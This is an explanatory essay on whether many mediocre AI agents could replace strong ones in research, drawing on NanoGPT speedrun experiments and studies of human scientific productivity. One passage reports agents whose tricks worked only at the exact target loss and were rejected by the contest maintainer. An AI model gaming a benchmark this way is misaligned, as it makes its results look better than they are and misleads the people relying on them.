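Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as they can. The model has 124 million parameters, about as many as the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Contestants use eight H100 chips and must bring the model's loss down to 3.28 on text it wasn't trained on. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At 3.28, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 4%. They must all use the same data, but they can change almost anything else, including the model's design.

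Each new record builds on the code of the previous one, and the whole history is public. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two. METR counts 38 contributors, ten of whom produced 90% of the speedup. Researchers can start an agent from any past record and compare its progress with what people did next.

A newer variant, the optimizer speedrun, keeps the model's design fixed as well as the data. Contestants can change only the optimizer (the method that adjusts the model's parameters during training) and related settings such as the size of each adjustment. They compete to reach the target in the fewest steps, or rounds of adjustments, however long each step takes. Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, describes this as closer to research than the main contest because contestants look for the best method instead of the fastest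 program.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* calls the speedrun a "model organism" for progress in algorithms, like fruit flies in genetics. Working on the speedrun resembles how AI companies train large models, some of which are now trained with Muon. But many tricks that help a tiny model won't help one a thousand times larger, and training is only one part of AI research. The public history also leaves out all the failed attempts.

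The contest suits weak systems because a computer can check a result within minutes. It also doesn't test whether an agent would choose a good research question, because the goal is fixed.

### What $10,000 buys

In July 2026, METR, the organisation behind the apple-picking model, used the main contest to compare agents with people by cost. It proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which human work becomes the better buy. Let S(x) be the percentage by which an agent speeds up training after spending x dollars, and let h be what people spend to achieve each 1%. The horizon is the budget x at which

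$$S(x)=\frac{x}{h}$$

With less money than that, the agent achieves more than people would. With more, people achieve more.

To estimate h, the researchers interviewed two of the most active contributors, who remembered spending 142 hours on six records that together gave a 9.8% improvement. They also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record, then raised its estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. This gave about 16 hours per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

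This figure is probably too low. One of the two contributors also spent about 500 hours during the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that comes to 28 hours each, more than the 24 hours the six records took on average. The estimate also leaves out the work of outside researchers whose papers inspired some of the records.

METR then ran six models once each, starting from record 78, which had a training time of about 86 seconds. Each agent could use 32 H100 chips and spend up to $10,000 over five days. The researchers retested every claimed improvement more than 40 times.

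Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but their gains were only noise. Training results vary a little from run to run, even when nobody changes the code. If an agent tries a hundred useless changes and keeps the one with the best score, that score will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations better than average, and this apparent gain grows with more attempts.

The other four models made real gains, with horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest speedup, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. At $2,500 per 1% speedup, people would have achieved about 4% for $10,000.

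The horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human costs. Dividing each horizon by the assumed cost gives the speedup at which people catch up:

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: speedup | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

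If people cost four times as much as METR assumes, the horizons are about four times as long, but the agents' speedups hardly change. By the time each agent had spent two or three thousand dollars, it had made nearly all the progress it was going to make. (The $14,400 is more than the run's budget, so it assumes that Opus 4.8 would have made almost no further progress.)

Some of that progress was also of little use. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and would have rejected tricks that worked only at the exact target loss. He especially liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which it found by studying where its training runs lost time. But he described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its solution, mostly by recombining the same few settings.

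METR thinks its harness was inefficient. The agents always had the 32 chips available and used them freely, so experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. A better harness would make the same progress cheaper, but METR doubts it would help the agents make much more progress. Record 78 also included some work by AI, which had probably used up some of the improvements that agents find easily.

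For the two older models, at least, spending more didn't make up for their weaker ability. Both stopped finding even apparent improvements early in their runs, and the rest of the budget added nothing. But one run per model is very little evidence when results vary so much in this contest.

### Eighteen models on the optimizer speedrun

In August, the AI company Prime Intellect ran a larger experiment for *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, testing 18 models on the optimizer speedrun in a total of 153 runs. Each run had eight H200 chips and no internet access. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, and the best result claimed by a human was 2,600. To set a record, an agent had to train the speedrun's model eight times from different random starting points, or seeds, and get an average loss below the target by a small margin.

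Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, which closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record. Claude Opus 5 closed 53.6% and GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%. These figures exaggerate the differences between models, because the company let promising runs continue for longer. The steps after 24 hours are a fairer comparison:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Gap closed after 24 hours | Fewest steps | Gap closed in the end | Days |
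|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 41% | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 36% | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 24% | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 16% | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 19% | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 25% | 3,105 | 26.8% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

Extra time made up for some of the difference in ability. In 3.6 days, Kimi K3 got well past where Fable 5 was after one day. But GPT-5.6 Sol still hadn't reached that point after 6.1 days.

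Prime Intellect also compared the models' best runs after the same number of hours, experiments and output tokens. Fable 5 and Opus 5 led on all three measures. If the weaker models had only been slower, they would have caught up when compared after the same number of experiments. The company concludes that the gap is "not only about volume".

Almost all the models came up with the same winning ideas but tested them differently. Weaker models often gave up on a whole family of ideas after one training run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice dropped a useful technique because of its own bugs. Weaker models also threw away small gains that would have added up.

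The stronger models ran borderline ideas on three seeds and used all eight only when a record seemed likely. They also went back to old results. A change that does nothing with one method may help with another, so Opus 5 retested an old setting and got a new record from it. Kimi K3 deleted two parts of its earlier record when a new technique made them useless. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it began trying pairs that were harmful separately but useful together.

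Good judgement about noise mattered too. The instructions gave the agents a slightly high estimate of the noise. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agents measured the noise themselves, and most of the best results came from those runs. In 42 runs, they also discovered that two methods can be compared much more precisely when trained from the same seed than from different seeds, which let them detect smaller improvements for the same money.

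The weak systems in this experiment produced the right ideas but failed to identify them as valuable, even though they could have tested any method reliably by running it eight times. This result supports the sceptics of substitution, though many of them think weak systems fail because they never produce the right ideas.

The ranking is uncertain. For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs and continued only the best one after about 24 hours. Two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart by then. Fable 5 led Opus 5 by only 35 steps at that stage, which could easily be luck, but it led GPT-5.5 by 224.

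The models' training data also ended at different dates, so newer models may have been trained on descriptions of optimizers that were absent from the older models' data. Cutting off internet access doesn't remove that advantage. Some of the gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 might therefore come from knowledge rather than research ability.

### Where the ideas came from

An earlier experiment shows how much outside ideas can matter. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents running GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked on the optimizer speedrun for two weeks in the spring. They did about 10,000 training runs and could read the methods human contestants were publishing at the time. Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 reached 2,950, both beating the human record of 2,990.

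In August, GPT-5.5 only got down to 3,234 steps. The rules for checking a record were slightly stricter by then, but that explains only about 40 steps of the 284-step gap. In the spring, GPT-5.5 had much more time, Opus 4.7's notes and the latest human methods. People also intervened about a hundred times across the two agents, mostly to ask what they were doing, but sometimes to correct them.

The agents depended heavily on those human methods. One of the most important, Contra-Muon, came from another contestant. Opus 4.7 found it only because somebody had to restart the agent, which then downloaded the latest submissions. When Prime Intellect accepted only ideas that passed a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline with any of those ideas.

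It is debatable how much this counts against the agents, since human contestants borrow too. METR classified the main contest's first 77 records and found that imported techniques had made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ones 3 times and newly invented ones 1.6 times. These factors multiply to give roughly the whole speedup. But METR later estimated that people need about eight times as many hours to get a 1% improvement from an invented technique as from an imported one. There was also less left to import once the contest had caught up with published research, and after January 2025, a third of the records were inventions.

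By April 2026, the contest's official history listed AI agents as contributors to four records, all fairly simple improvements. One agent noticed that one of the program's settings had no effect, which people had missed for months. METR points out that four randomly chosen human records from the same period might not have been very different.

The agents had no internet access in August, so they couldn't copy new submissions, but Prime Intellect still found no fundamentally new method in any run. Even Fable 5 won with combinations of techniques that resembled published ones. The company can't tell whether the contest discourages new ideas or the models can't produce them.

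*NanoGPT-Bench* is a test from Intology, a company that builds research agents. The agents tested recovered only 9.3% of the progress that people had made over about five months. They had about 2.7 days, eight H100 chips and no internet access, and they used most of their computing power to tune settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reasoned about new algorithms more often than OpenAI's Codex did, but tended to avoid building them. We can't directly compare the 9.3% with Fable 5's 81.7%, because each percentage depends on where the agents started and which human work they had to match.

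The May experiment also tested sharing on a small scale. When the two agents worked separately, Opus 4.7 reached 3,100 steps and GPT-5.5 reached 3,296. After each wrote down its best ideas for the other, GPT-5.5 improved to 3,205. In the next round, both started from everything the two had learned and finished at 3,040 and 3,037. So a weaker agent could build on a stronger one's results, though that is a much smaller achievement than producing them itself.

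### Karpathy's eight agents

Karpathy tried something closer to a real research group. Rhodes reports in *Karpathy's multi-agent research org experiment* that Karpathy ran eight agents, four using Claude and four using Codex, with one GPU each. They had to remove one component from nanochat, his small language model project, without making the model worse. In some trials all eight worked independently, while in others a "chief scientist" gave work to junior researchers.

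The agents had no trouble working in parallel. Karpathy found them "very good at implementing any given well-scoped and described idea" but bad at coming up with ideas themselves. They skipped obvious comparisons and didn't allow for differences in computing time. One agent reported that a bigger network had a lower loss, but this didn't help answer the question, because a bigger network also uses more computing power and so almost always has a lower loss.

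Adding agents wouldn't fix a mistake like that if they all accepted the same bad comparison. A chief scientist could catch it, but Karpathy's was also an AI model, and Karpathy had to explain the problem himself.

Soon afterwards, Karpathy had much more success with the single agent that found about 20 improvements to his training code. This was probably because of its task, which was to lower one number by adjusting a program of only 630 lines. The agent could test each change and keep what worked. According to The Decoder, Karpathy now thinks researchers should remove themselves from the process where success can be measured objectively, but he expects AI to do worse on anything "softer". He still believes in large groups of agents. He predicts that every leading AI developer will use them for this kind of work, and says that getting them to work on much larger programs is "just engineering"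 (Fortune, 2026).

His trial was informal and did not compare the group with a single stronger agent. It shows that eight agents from early 2026 made a poor research group, but not whether eighty would have done better.

### Many weak runs against one strong run

None of these studies pooled many runs of a weak model and compared them with one run of a strong model at equal cost. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that the benefit of adding agents often shrinks very quickly on harder problems, but he says there is less experimental data than he would like.

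The August results allow a rough estimate of how much extra runs would help when agents work separately. If two runs of a model are 54 steps apart on average after a day, and results follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 48 steps. The best of three runs should beat the average run by about 0.85 standard deviations, and the best of a hundred by about 2.5. Running GPT-5.5 a hundred times instead of three would save about 80 more steps. It would reach roughly 3,154 steps in a day, still 144 behind Fable 5. A weak model's results may not follow a bell curve, but more separate runs alone seem unlikely to close the gap at any reasonable cost.

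A weak model's low price doesn't help much here either, because its experiments cost as much as a strong model's. If 80% of a research budget goes on experiments, as in METR's runs, switching to a free model would let a laboratory run only 25% more experiments for the same money. In mathematics, where nearly all the cost is in running the model, the saving could be much larger.

Agents that share results might do a lot better than this estimate. The weak models' main fault was rejecting good ideas after careless tests. If each agent wrongly rejected a good idea half the time, and their mistakes were independent, all ten members of a group would reject it only about once in a thousand cases. The group could then use the eight-seed test to find out which of the surviving ideas worked. But careless tests also make bad ideas look good, so the group would have to run the eight-seed test on many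 bad ideas too. Copies of one model might also well reject the same good ideas for the same reasons.

Prime Intellect has published the full records of its runs, which should make it possible to count how many of Fable 5's winning ideas at least one weaker agent had already tried and dropped. The company suggests a mixed team in which cheaper models would write the code or monitor the experiments, presumably while a stronger one decided what to test.

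## How much does human science depend on its best researchers?

Human science has combined a few very able people with many ordinary ones for centuries, while researchers have only recently begun to compare weak and strong AI models on the same research problem. If ordinary scientists do much of the work that matters, it looks more plausible that many mediocre AI systems could replace one capable scientist. If nearly all progress comes from a few people, large numbers of these systems may achieve little.

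### Ortega and Newton

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science owed much of its progress to men "astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre" (translation quoted in The Spectator, 1972). The Ortega hypothesis, which sociologists named after this passage, holds that science advances through many modest contributions and that breakthroughs couldn't happen without them. Ortega himself would probably have disagreed, because he thought that geniuses create a framework in which ordinary people can then do useful and almost mechanical work.

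The opposing Newton hypothesis holds that great scientists build mainly on the work of other great scientists, and that most other research makes little difference. Its name comes from Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants.

Neither hypothesis is quite a claim about whether many ordinary researchers could replace a few excellent ones. Every breakthrough might depend on modest work, as the Ortega hypothesis says, and still require a very able person to combine that work. Or a few stars might do all the important work today, even though ordinary researchers could also do it if a thousand times as many of them tried.

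Jonathan and Stephen Cole tested the Ortega hypothesis on physicists in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972). According to Nintil's *Newton hypothesis*, a blog post that reviews this research, they took the most cited paper by each of 84 physicists and looked at whose work it cited. About 60% of the citations went to researchers in the nine leading departments, which had 21% of all physicists, so a physicist in one of those departments received on average five to six times as many citations as a physicist elsewhere. Papers of minor importance also relied mostly on the elite.

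The Coles suggested that physics might advance just as fast with far fewer physicists. They considered the objection that 15% to 20% of the work cited in important papers came from outside the elite. They answered that the scientists who did this work had many "functional equivalents", other people who could have done the same work. It would be hard to replace Murray Gell-Mann, one of the physicists who proposed quarks, but much easier to replace somebody he cited once. If they are right, some work is necessary for science but within the reach of many people. Mediocre AI systems could probably take over that work first.

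One of the Coles later found evidence against cutting the number of physicists. Hiring of assistant professors in physics rose and then fell between 1963 and 1975. If the extra people had been weaker, the share who did influential work should have dropped as hiring rose. Cole and Meyer (1985) found that this share hardly changed, so more hiring had produced more good physicists. Most of those hired still had little influence. Of those who started between 1963 and 1965, 45% received no citations in the study's data over 11 years.

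Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010) ran a much larger test in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*. They took all the papers that 6,578 journals published in 2003, including about 249,000 in the life sciences, and ranked these papers and the ones they cited by citation count. If the Ortega hypothesis were true, they reasoned, top papers and ordinary papers would draw equally on work of medium impact. But in all four broad fields they studied, the top 1% of papers drew more heavily on earlier top-1% papers than ordinary papers did. In the life sciences, more than half of the top papers' references were to those earlier top-1% papers. The differences were much smaller in the physical and social sciences.

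Authors might cite papers because they are already famous. To check this, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, because researchers publishing in 2003 couldn't have known how popular those would become. The results barely changed. They could still be explained by busy topics, where everybody collects a lot of citations, mostly from other people working on the same topic. Bornmann and colleagues also accept that top papers cite a fair amount of medium-impact work, and that nobody knows whether the top papers could have existed without it.

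Some of the pattern may come from good judgement about other people's work, which looks a lot like research taste. *Correlated Impact Dynamics in Science* (2023) gives the example of experimenters who saw very early that the physicist John Goodenough's predictions were important, and whose own papers were later highly cited.

### The influence that nobody cites

The main objection to these studies is that scientists don't cite everything they use. MacRoberts and MacRoberts argued in the 1980s that bibliographies are badly incomplete. An author may cite one recent paper and leave out the ten older ones it relied on. Experimental physicists seldom mention the many people who improved the instruments they depend on over decades.

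Nintil replies that if papers cited everything they relied on, elite scientists would probably look even more important. For example, biologists constantly use PCR, a method for copying DNA, without citing the people who developed it. This argument seems right for famous methods but less so for the work of technicians who keep a laboratory running, and Nintil acknowledges that nobody has tested it.

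The Ortega hypothesis holds that scientific progress depends on small contributions from many average researchers. To defend it by appealing to influence that citations miss, one would have to show that this influence is important, widely spread and hard to replace. The last condition is the most doubtful, since many different people could have made most small improvements to an instrument. But the argument for replacing a capable scientist with many mediocre AI systems doesn't require that condition. If anything, it is stronger if the uncited work is easy to replace, because then a mediocre system could do it.

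### How unequal is scientific output?

Scientists differ enormously in how much they publish. According to Lotka's law, the number of authors who write n papers is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n^2}$$

For every hundred people who write only one paper, about one person writes ten. If nobody writes more than 99 papers, the 6% of authors who write ten or more produce 45% of all papers.

In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested that in a field of N authors, √N of them write half the papers. That would be ten people in a field of 100, or 100 in a field of 10,000.

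Lotka's law has held up fairly well against later data, although the exponent varies between disciplines. Price's law has not held up, and it also has a theoretical problem, because its prediction depends on where a field begins and ends. If two separate fields of 100 authors both follow the law, ten people in each write half of that field's papers, so 20 people write half the papers across the two fields. But if the two are counted as a single field of 200 authors, the law predicts only 14.

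Scientific output is very concentrated even without Price's law. Nintil cites a study by Ioannidis and colleagues (2014) of the 15 million scientists who published anything between 1996 and 2011. About 150,000 of them, or 1%, published every year. That group accounted for 40% of all papers and 87% of those with more than a thousand citations. However, a paper can have many authors, and some of these scientists presumably ran large laboratories where others did much of the work.

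### Shockley's eight hurdles

William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, offered an explanation for these differences in 1957. He had counted the papers and patents of researchers at several laboratories and found that most produced few while a small number produced a great many. The blog post *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers* describes his explanation. To publish a paper, he thought, a researcher has to clear eight hurdles:

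- think of a good problem
- work on it
- recognise a worthwhile result
- decide when to stop and write it up
- write well enough
- learn from criticism
- submit the paper to a journal
- persist in making changes

If a researcher clears the first hurdle with probability p₁, the second with probability p₂ and so on, then

$$\text{papers per year}\propto p_1p_2p_3\cdots p_8$$

This is the same multiplication as in Kremer's O-ring model, but within a single person. It turns small advantages into large ones:

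| Advantage at every hurdle | Output compared with average |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 times |
| 25% | 6 times |
| 50% | 26 times |

The formula also explains why the logarithm of output in Shockley's data roughly followed a bell curve. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the sum of many independent quantities tends to follow a bell curve.

If he was right, a scientist could publish 26 times as much as a colleague without being more than 50% better at anything, so very unequal output is compatible with a narrow range of human ability. But no probability can exceed 100%, so someone can be 50% better than average at clearing a hurdle only if the average scientist clears it no more than two-thirds of the time. The average scientist probably clears a hurdle as simple as submitting a paper more often than that.

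By Shockley's reasoning, though, 26 average researchers would publish as many papers as the star. They would fall short only if average researchers had no chance of clearing one of the hurdles, or if the star's papers were also better. One reader of the blog post pointed out that a team could also divide up the hurdles. If eight people were each 50% better than average at a different hurdle, and could hand a project along without losing anything, their projects would succeed as often as the star's.

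Shockley's evidence can't establish that his explanation is correct. Zener (1970) fitted the same data closely using three factors, which he interpreted as curiosity, intellectual tools and drive, instead of Shockley's eight. He noted that Shockley's samples were too small to distinguish his formula from the usual ones. Early success could also produce a similar pattern without any difference in ability, because it attracts money and collaborators that make the next success easier. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect.

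### What happens when a star dies

To find out how much a scientist matters, researchers would ideally remove one from a field at random and see what changed. Sudden deaths come close to this because they are usually unrelated to how the field was doing.

In *Superstar Extinction* (2010), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly. They compared the stars' co-authors with similar scientists whose own star co-authors were still alive. After a star's death, co-authors' publication rates fell by a lasting 5% to 8%. The size of the fall depended more on how similar the two scientists' topics were than on whether they worked in the same place, which suggests that co-authors mainly lost a source of ideas.

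A fall of 5% to 8% is modest for one person, but the losses add up across many collaborators. If a star had 50 collaborators, their combined loss would equal the output of two and a half to four typical collaborators, in addition to the star's own lost output. Still, the collaborators kept more than 90% of their output without the star.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied how whole fields changed after the deaths of 452 star scientists. Former collaborators published less in the star's field, but scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8% more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier work, and an unusually large share of them became highly cited. The researchers think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leader in the field while that person was alive.

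This counts against the strongest form of the Newton hypothesis, because the fields carried on, and partly in better directions. It also shows that a dominant scientist can hold other people back, an effect that paper counts and citations don't measure. But it doesn't show that mediocre researchers took the star's place. The newcomers may have been very able people who had been working on something else, and American life science has many such people.

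### The dismissals in Nazi Germany

In 1933, the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities. Mathematics lost about 18% of its professors within two years, including some of the best in the world. The economist Fabian Waldinger could compare departments because some lost many people and others none.

In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Waldinger found no evidence that the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their jobs became less productive when their departments lost able colleagues. This doesn't necessarily contradict the studies of star scientists' deaths, since most colleagues in a department don't write papers together.

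PhD students were affected much more. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger estimated that raising the quality of a mathematics department's professors by one standard deviation made its students 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become full professors.

*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016) compares the dismissals of scientists with the wartime bombing of university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the damage was still visible decades later. The same percentage loss of buildings lowered output by about 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect disappeared. Losing star scientists did particular harm, apparently because they had attracted other good scientists.

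Together, these studies suggest that much of a great scientist's value comes from training students and improving later hiring. This makes great scientists more important than we would think judging by their papers alone. The same reasoning hardly applies to AI, because a developer can copy a trained model instead of having a great model spend years teaching a new one.

### Olympiad scores and later research

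Scientists' success depends on money, good colleagues and reputation as well as ability. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) partly separates ability from these other factors by using a measure of talent from before its subjects' careers began. It follows people who competed as teenagers, between 1981 and 2000, in the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants can score up to 42 points on six hard problems.

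Each extra point was associated with 2.6% more mathematics papers later in life and 4.5% more citations. If those percentages compound, a contestant who scored 15 points more than another would write about 1.5 times as many papers and receive about 1.9 times as many citations. That is a clear difference, but it is small compared with the gaps Lotka's law describes. But all the contestants were exceptional, so the study can't show how they compare with an average mathematician.

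The difference was far larger for the greatest achievements. Olympiad gold medallists were about fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as people with a PhD from one of the ten leading mathematics departments. So talent seems to matter much more for the best results than for the number of papers. This may be the strongest evidence against substitution in the literature on human scientists, since it compares the medallists with highly trained mathematicians rather than ordinary adults.

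Circumstances also mattered. Contestants from low-income countries later produced 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations than equally high scorers from rich countries, a gap comparable to the effect of ten or fifteen extra points. The study can't fully separate talent from fame, because an Olympiad medal helps a student get into a good university.

### Do small teams make the bigger discoveries?

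In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), whose final version appeared in *Nature* in 2019, Wu, Wang and Evans approached the question through team size. They analysed 65 million papers, patents and software projects using the disruption index. Take all the later papers that cite a given paper, or anything on its reference list. Let a be the number that cite only the paper itself, b the number that cite both it and its references, and c the number that cite only its references. The index is

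$$D=\frac{a-b}{a+b+c}$$

The disruption index, D, runs from −1 to 1. If a paper replaces earlier work, later authors cite it but not its sources, and D is high. If it develops earlier ideas, they cite both, and D is low. Wu, Wang and Evans found that D fell as teams grew. They concluded that small teams tend to open new directions, while large teams develop existing ones.

That conclusion is now in serious doubt. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) points out that larger teams cite more references. A longer reference list gives later authors more chances to cite something on it, which raises b and c and so lowers D even if the paper is just as original. Using about 60 million papers, the researchers reproduced the original result, but when they gave teams of every size the same distribution of reference counts, larger teams scored as more disruptive.

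Lin, Li and Wu (2025) had already defended the original finding in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*. They say it holds after controlling for the number of references, and that counting citations over only five years can wrongly reverse it, because small teams' best work may take ten years or more to gain recognition. The two sides therefore reach different conclusions after controlling for the number of references, apparently because they do so in different ways.

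Even if the original result is correct, it doesn't show that adding people makes a team less original. Scientists may choose small teams for risky ideas and large ones for big, predictable projects. The index also doesn't measure the ability of a team's members. The original result is therefore weak evidence against large groups of AI agents, and the 2026 result is equally weak evidence for them.

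### Fame, resources and copies

How much of this carries over to AI depends partly on why top human researchers do better. If they are cited mostly because they are famous, the gap in ability is smaller than it looks, and it would take fewer weak AI systems to match a capable one.

Fame seems to explain fairly little of why top scientists are cited so much. The Coles found that physicists who would win a Nobel Prize within the next few years received an average of 62 citations in 1961, compared with 42 for recent winners and 5.5 for other scientists. Nintil describes a study of scientists who won a prestigious research appointment. Their earlier papers gained only about one extra citation each on average, and those from more than two years before the award gained none. But these scientists already had strong reputations when they won, so the results are weak evidence about luck at the start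 of a career.

Resources are harder to dismiss as an explanation for top researchers' success. In a Dutch study that Nintil cites, young scientists who won a major grant later received about three times as much funding as those who didn't, and were twice as likely to become full professors. But winners near the cutoff were cited no more than applicants who narrowly missed it. The grants apparently helped winners' careers more reliably than they improved their research.

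With AI, researchers can remove most of these differences by giving a weak model and a strong model the same chips and the same problem. Prime Intellect's August experiment did roughly this, although it gave promising runs more time. The stronger models still led when compared after the same number of experiments. An AI model also can't benefit from famous colleagues or a good job unless someone arranges it.

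The biggest difference between AI systems and human researchers is that AI systems can be copied. Universities can't hire a second Gell-Mann, so they employ many other physicists as well. A company with one AI system as good as Gell-Mann could run thousands of copies. If science depends heavily on its best researchers, a field might gain little from AI until the first system of that quality appeared, and then gain a great deal very quickly.

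Copying is less useful before that point, and evidence from human science that large numbers help can be misleading. When universities hired more physicists in the 1960s, each new person had a different mind, and a few turned out to be exceptional. If one physicist in a thousand is exceptional, hiring 10,000 more will bring in about ten exceptional physicists, while making 10,000 copies of a mediocre AI system will add no exceptional researchers, though one of the copies may get lucky.

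## How long AI has taken to go from average to expert, and what forecasters expect

If research needs exceptional ability, and copies of a mediocre AI system can't supply it, then AI can't do science until individual systems improve. There is now some evidence of how long that takes. AI has gone from beginner to expert in several games, and in 2026 developers and outside researchers published a good deal about how much research AI does.

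### Choosing a start and an end

AI's abilities are so uneven that there is no agreed date for when it reaches either human-level or research-grade ability. The time between the two therefore depends heavily on which dates we choose.

In mathematics, a reasonable end date for the move from average to expert is September 2026, when Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved open Erdős problems. The delay was two years and four months if we start from GPT-4o, one of the two models that Yudkowsky associates with the village idiot. It was 13 months if we start from the August 2025 release of GPT-5, which Hendrycks and colleagues gave full marks for mathematics. If we start from the first AI to pass their whole test, the delay is negative, because probably none has passed it yet.

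People can also disagree about the end date. Someone who counts any publishable result would choose an earlier date, while Wolf, who wants AI to question a field's assumptions, would probably say that AI hasn't reached expert level yet.

How soon AI matches experts also depends on the time allowed for the task. Chess programs first threatened the best players in fast games, where people couldn't plan deeply. People who had days to analyse each move stayed ahead of the programs for longer. RE-Bench showed the same pattern in AI research, with agents ahead of experts after two hours but behind them after 32.

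Tests that cover the whole range from average to expert would help, but few exist. On most tests hard enough for experts, ordinary adults would all score close to zero. Tests also saturate, meaning that the best systems score too high to be told apart. Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's AI institute, reports that tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate within months.

Another problem is that most tests of AI research are about software engineering, and leave out coming up with ideas and deciding which to pursue (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026). A model could therefore go from average to expert on these tests without acquiring research taste.

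### Crossing times in games

AI Impacts has estimated how long AI took to cross the human range in several narrow tasks:

| Task | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner | better than any person | about 50 years |
| English draughts (checkers) | beginner | better than any person | about 38 years |
| Go | beginner | better than any person | over 30 years |
| StarCraft (a computer strategy game) | beginner | high professional | about 21 years |
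| Recognising what is in a picture | untrained person | trained person | 3 years |

Some of the dates behind these figures are uncertain. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates beginner-level play to about 1956, but AI might have reached that level as late as 1960, which would make the crossing about four years shorter. AI Impacts has also estimated that the smaller step from good amateur to world-class play took 40 years. This is longer than its estimate for the entire crossing, so the two estimates must rest on different dates.

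In StarCraft, AI began crossing the range of human skill when the game came out in 1998, because it included a computer opponent about as good as an untrained person. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), this opponent had information that a human player wouldn't have, so even this comparison favors the computer.

The rating scale can also distort how fast a program seems to improve. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) notes that the top human ratings seem to be closer together than the lower ones. If so, a program that improved steadily would pass through the professional ranks faster than the amateur ones, and might appear to leap suddenly at the end.

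The games show that AI doesn't always get from average to expert quickly, but they are a poor guide to how long it will take in science. AI took decades in the games, but for most of that time computers were far slower than today's, and few people worked on each game. The one fast case was image recognition, where the gap between average and expert was much smaller than in science. A "trained" person there had practised sorting pictures into the test's categories, which takes far less time than becoming a scientist.

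### Mathematics since 2025

AI has recently improved much faster in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4, another Epoch AI test, consists of research-level problems with known answers. When it launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of them. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had yet solved. Epoch AI declared the test saturated 14 months after its launch.

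The two scores come from slightly different sets of problems, because Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and released a corrected set in June 2026. But the corrections explain little of the rise. Even if errors had made 42% of the Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, the early score of 5% would be only about 9% on the rest.

The 14 months cover only the upper part of the human range, though, because an ordinary adult would probably solve none of these problems. Astra's score also didn't mean that it could do most mathematical research. In the same month, it solved only two of 68 open Erdős problems, with one attempt at each. Those problems may simply be harder, but they also differ from questions with known answers, which somebody has already shown can be solved.

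### What AI companies report

In 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set two targets for AI that does AI research. According to The Information, they were a system at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and one that could do more advanced research by March 2028.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met the first target. It defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people.

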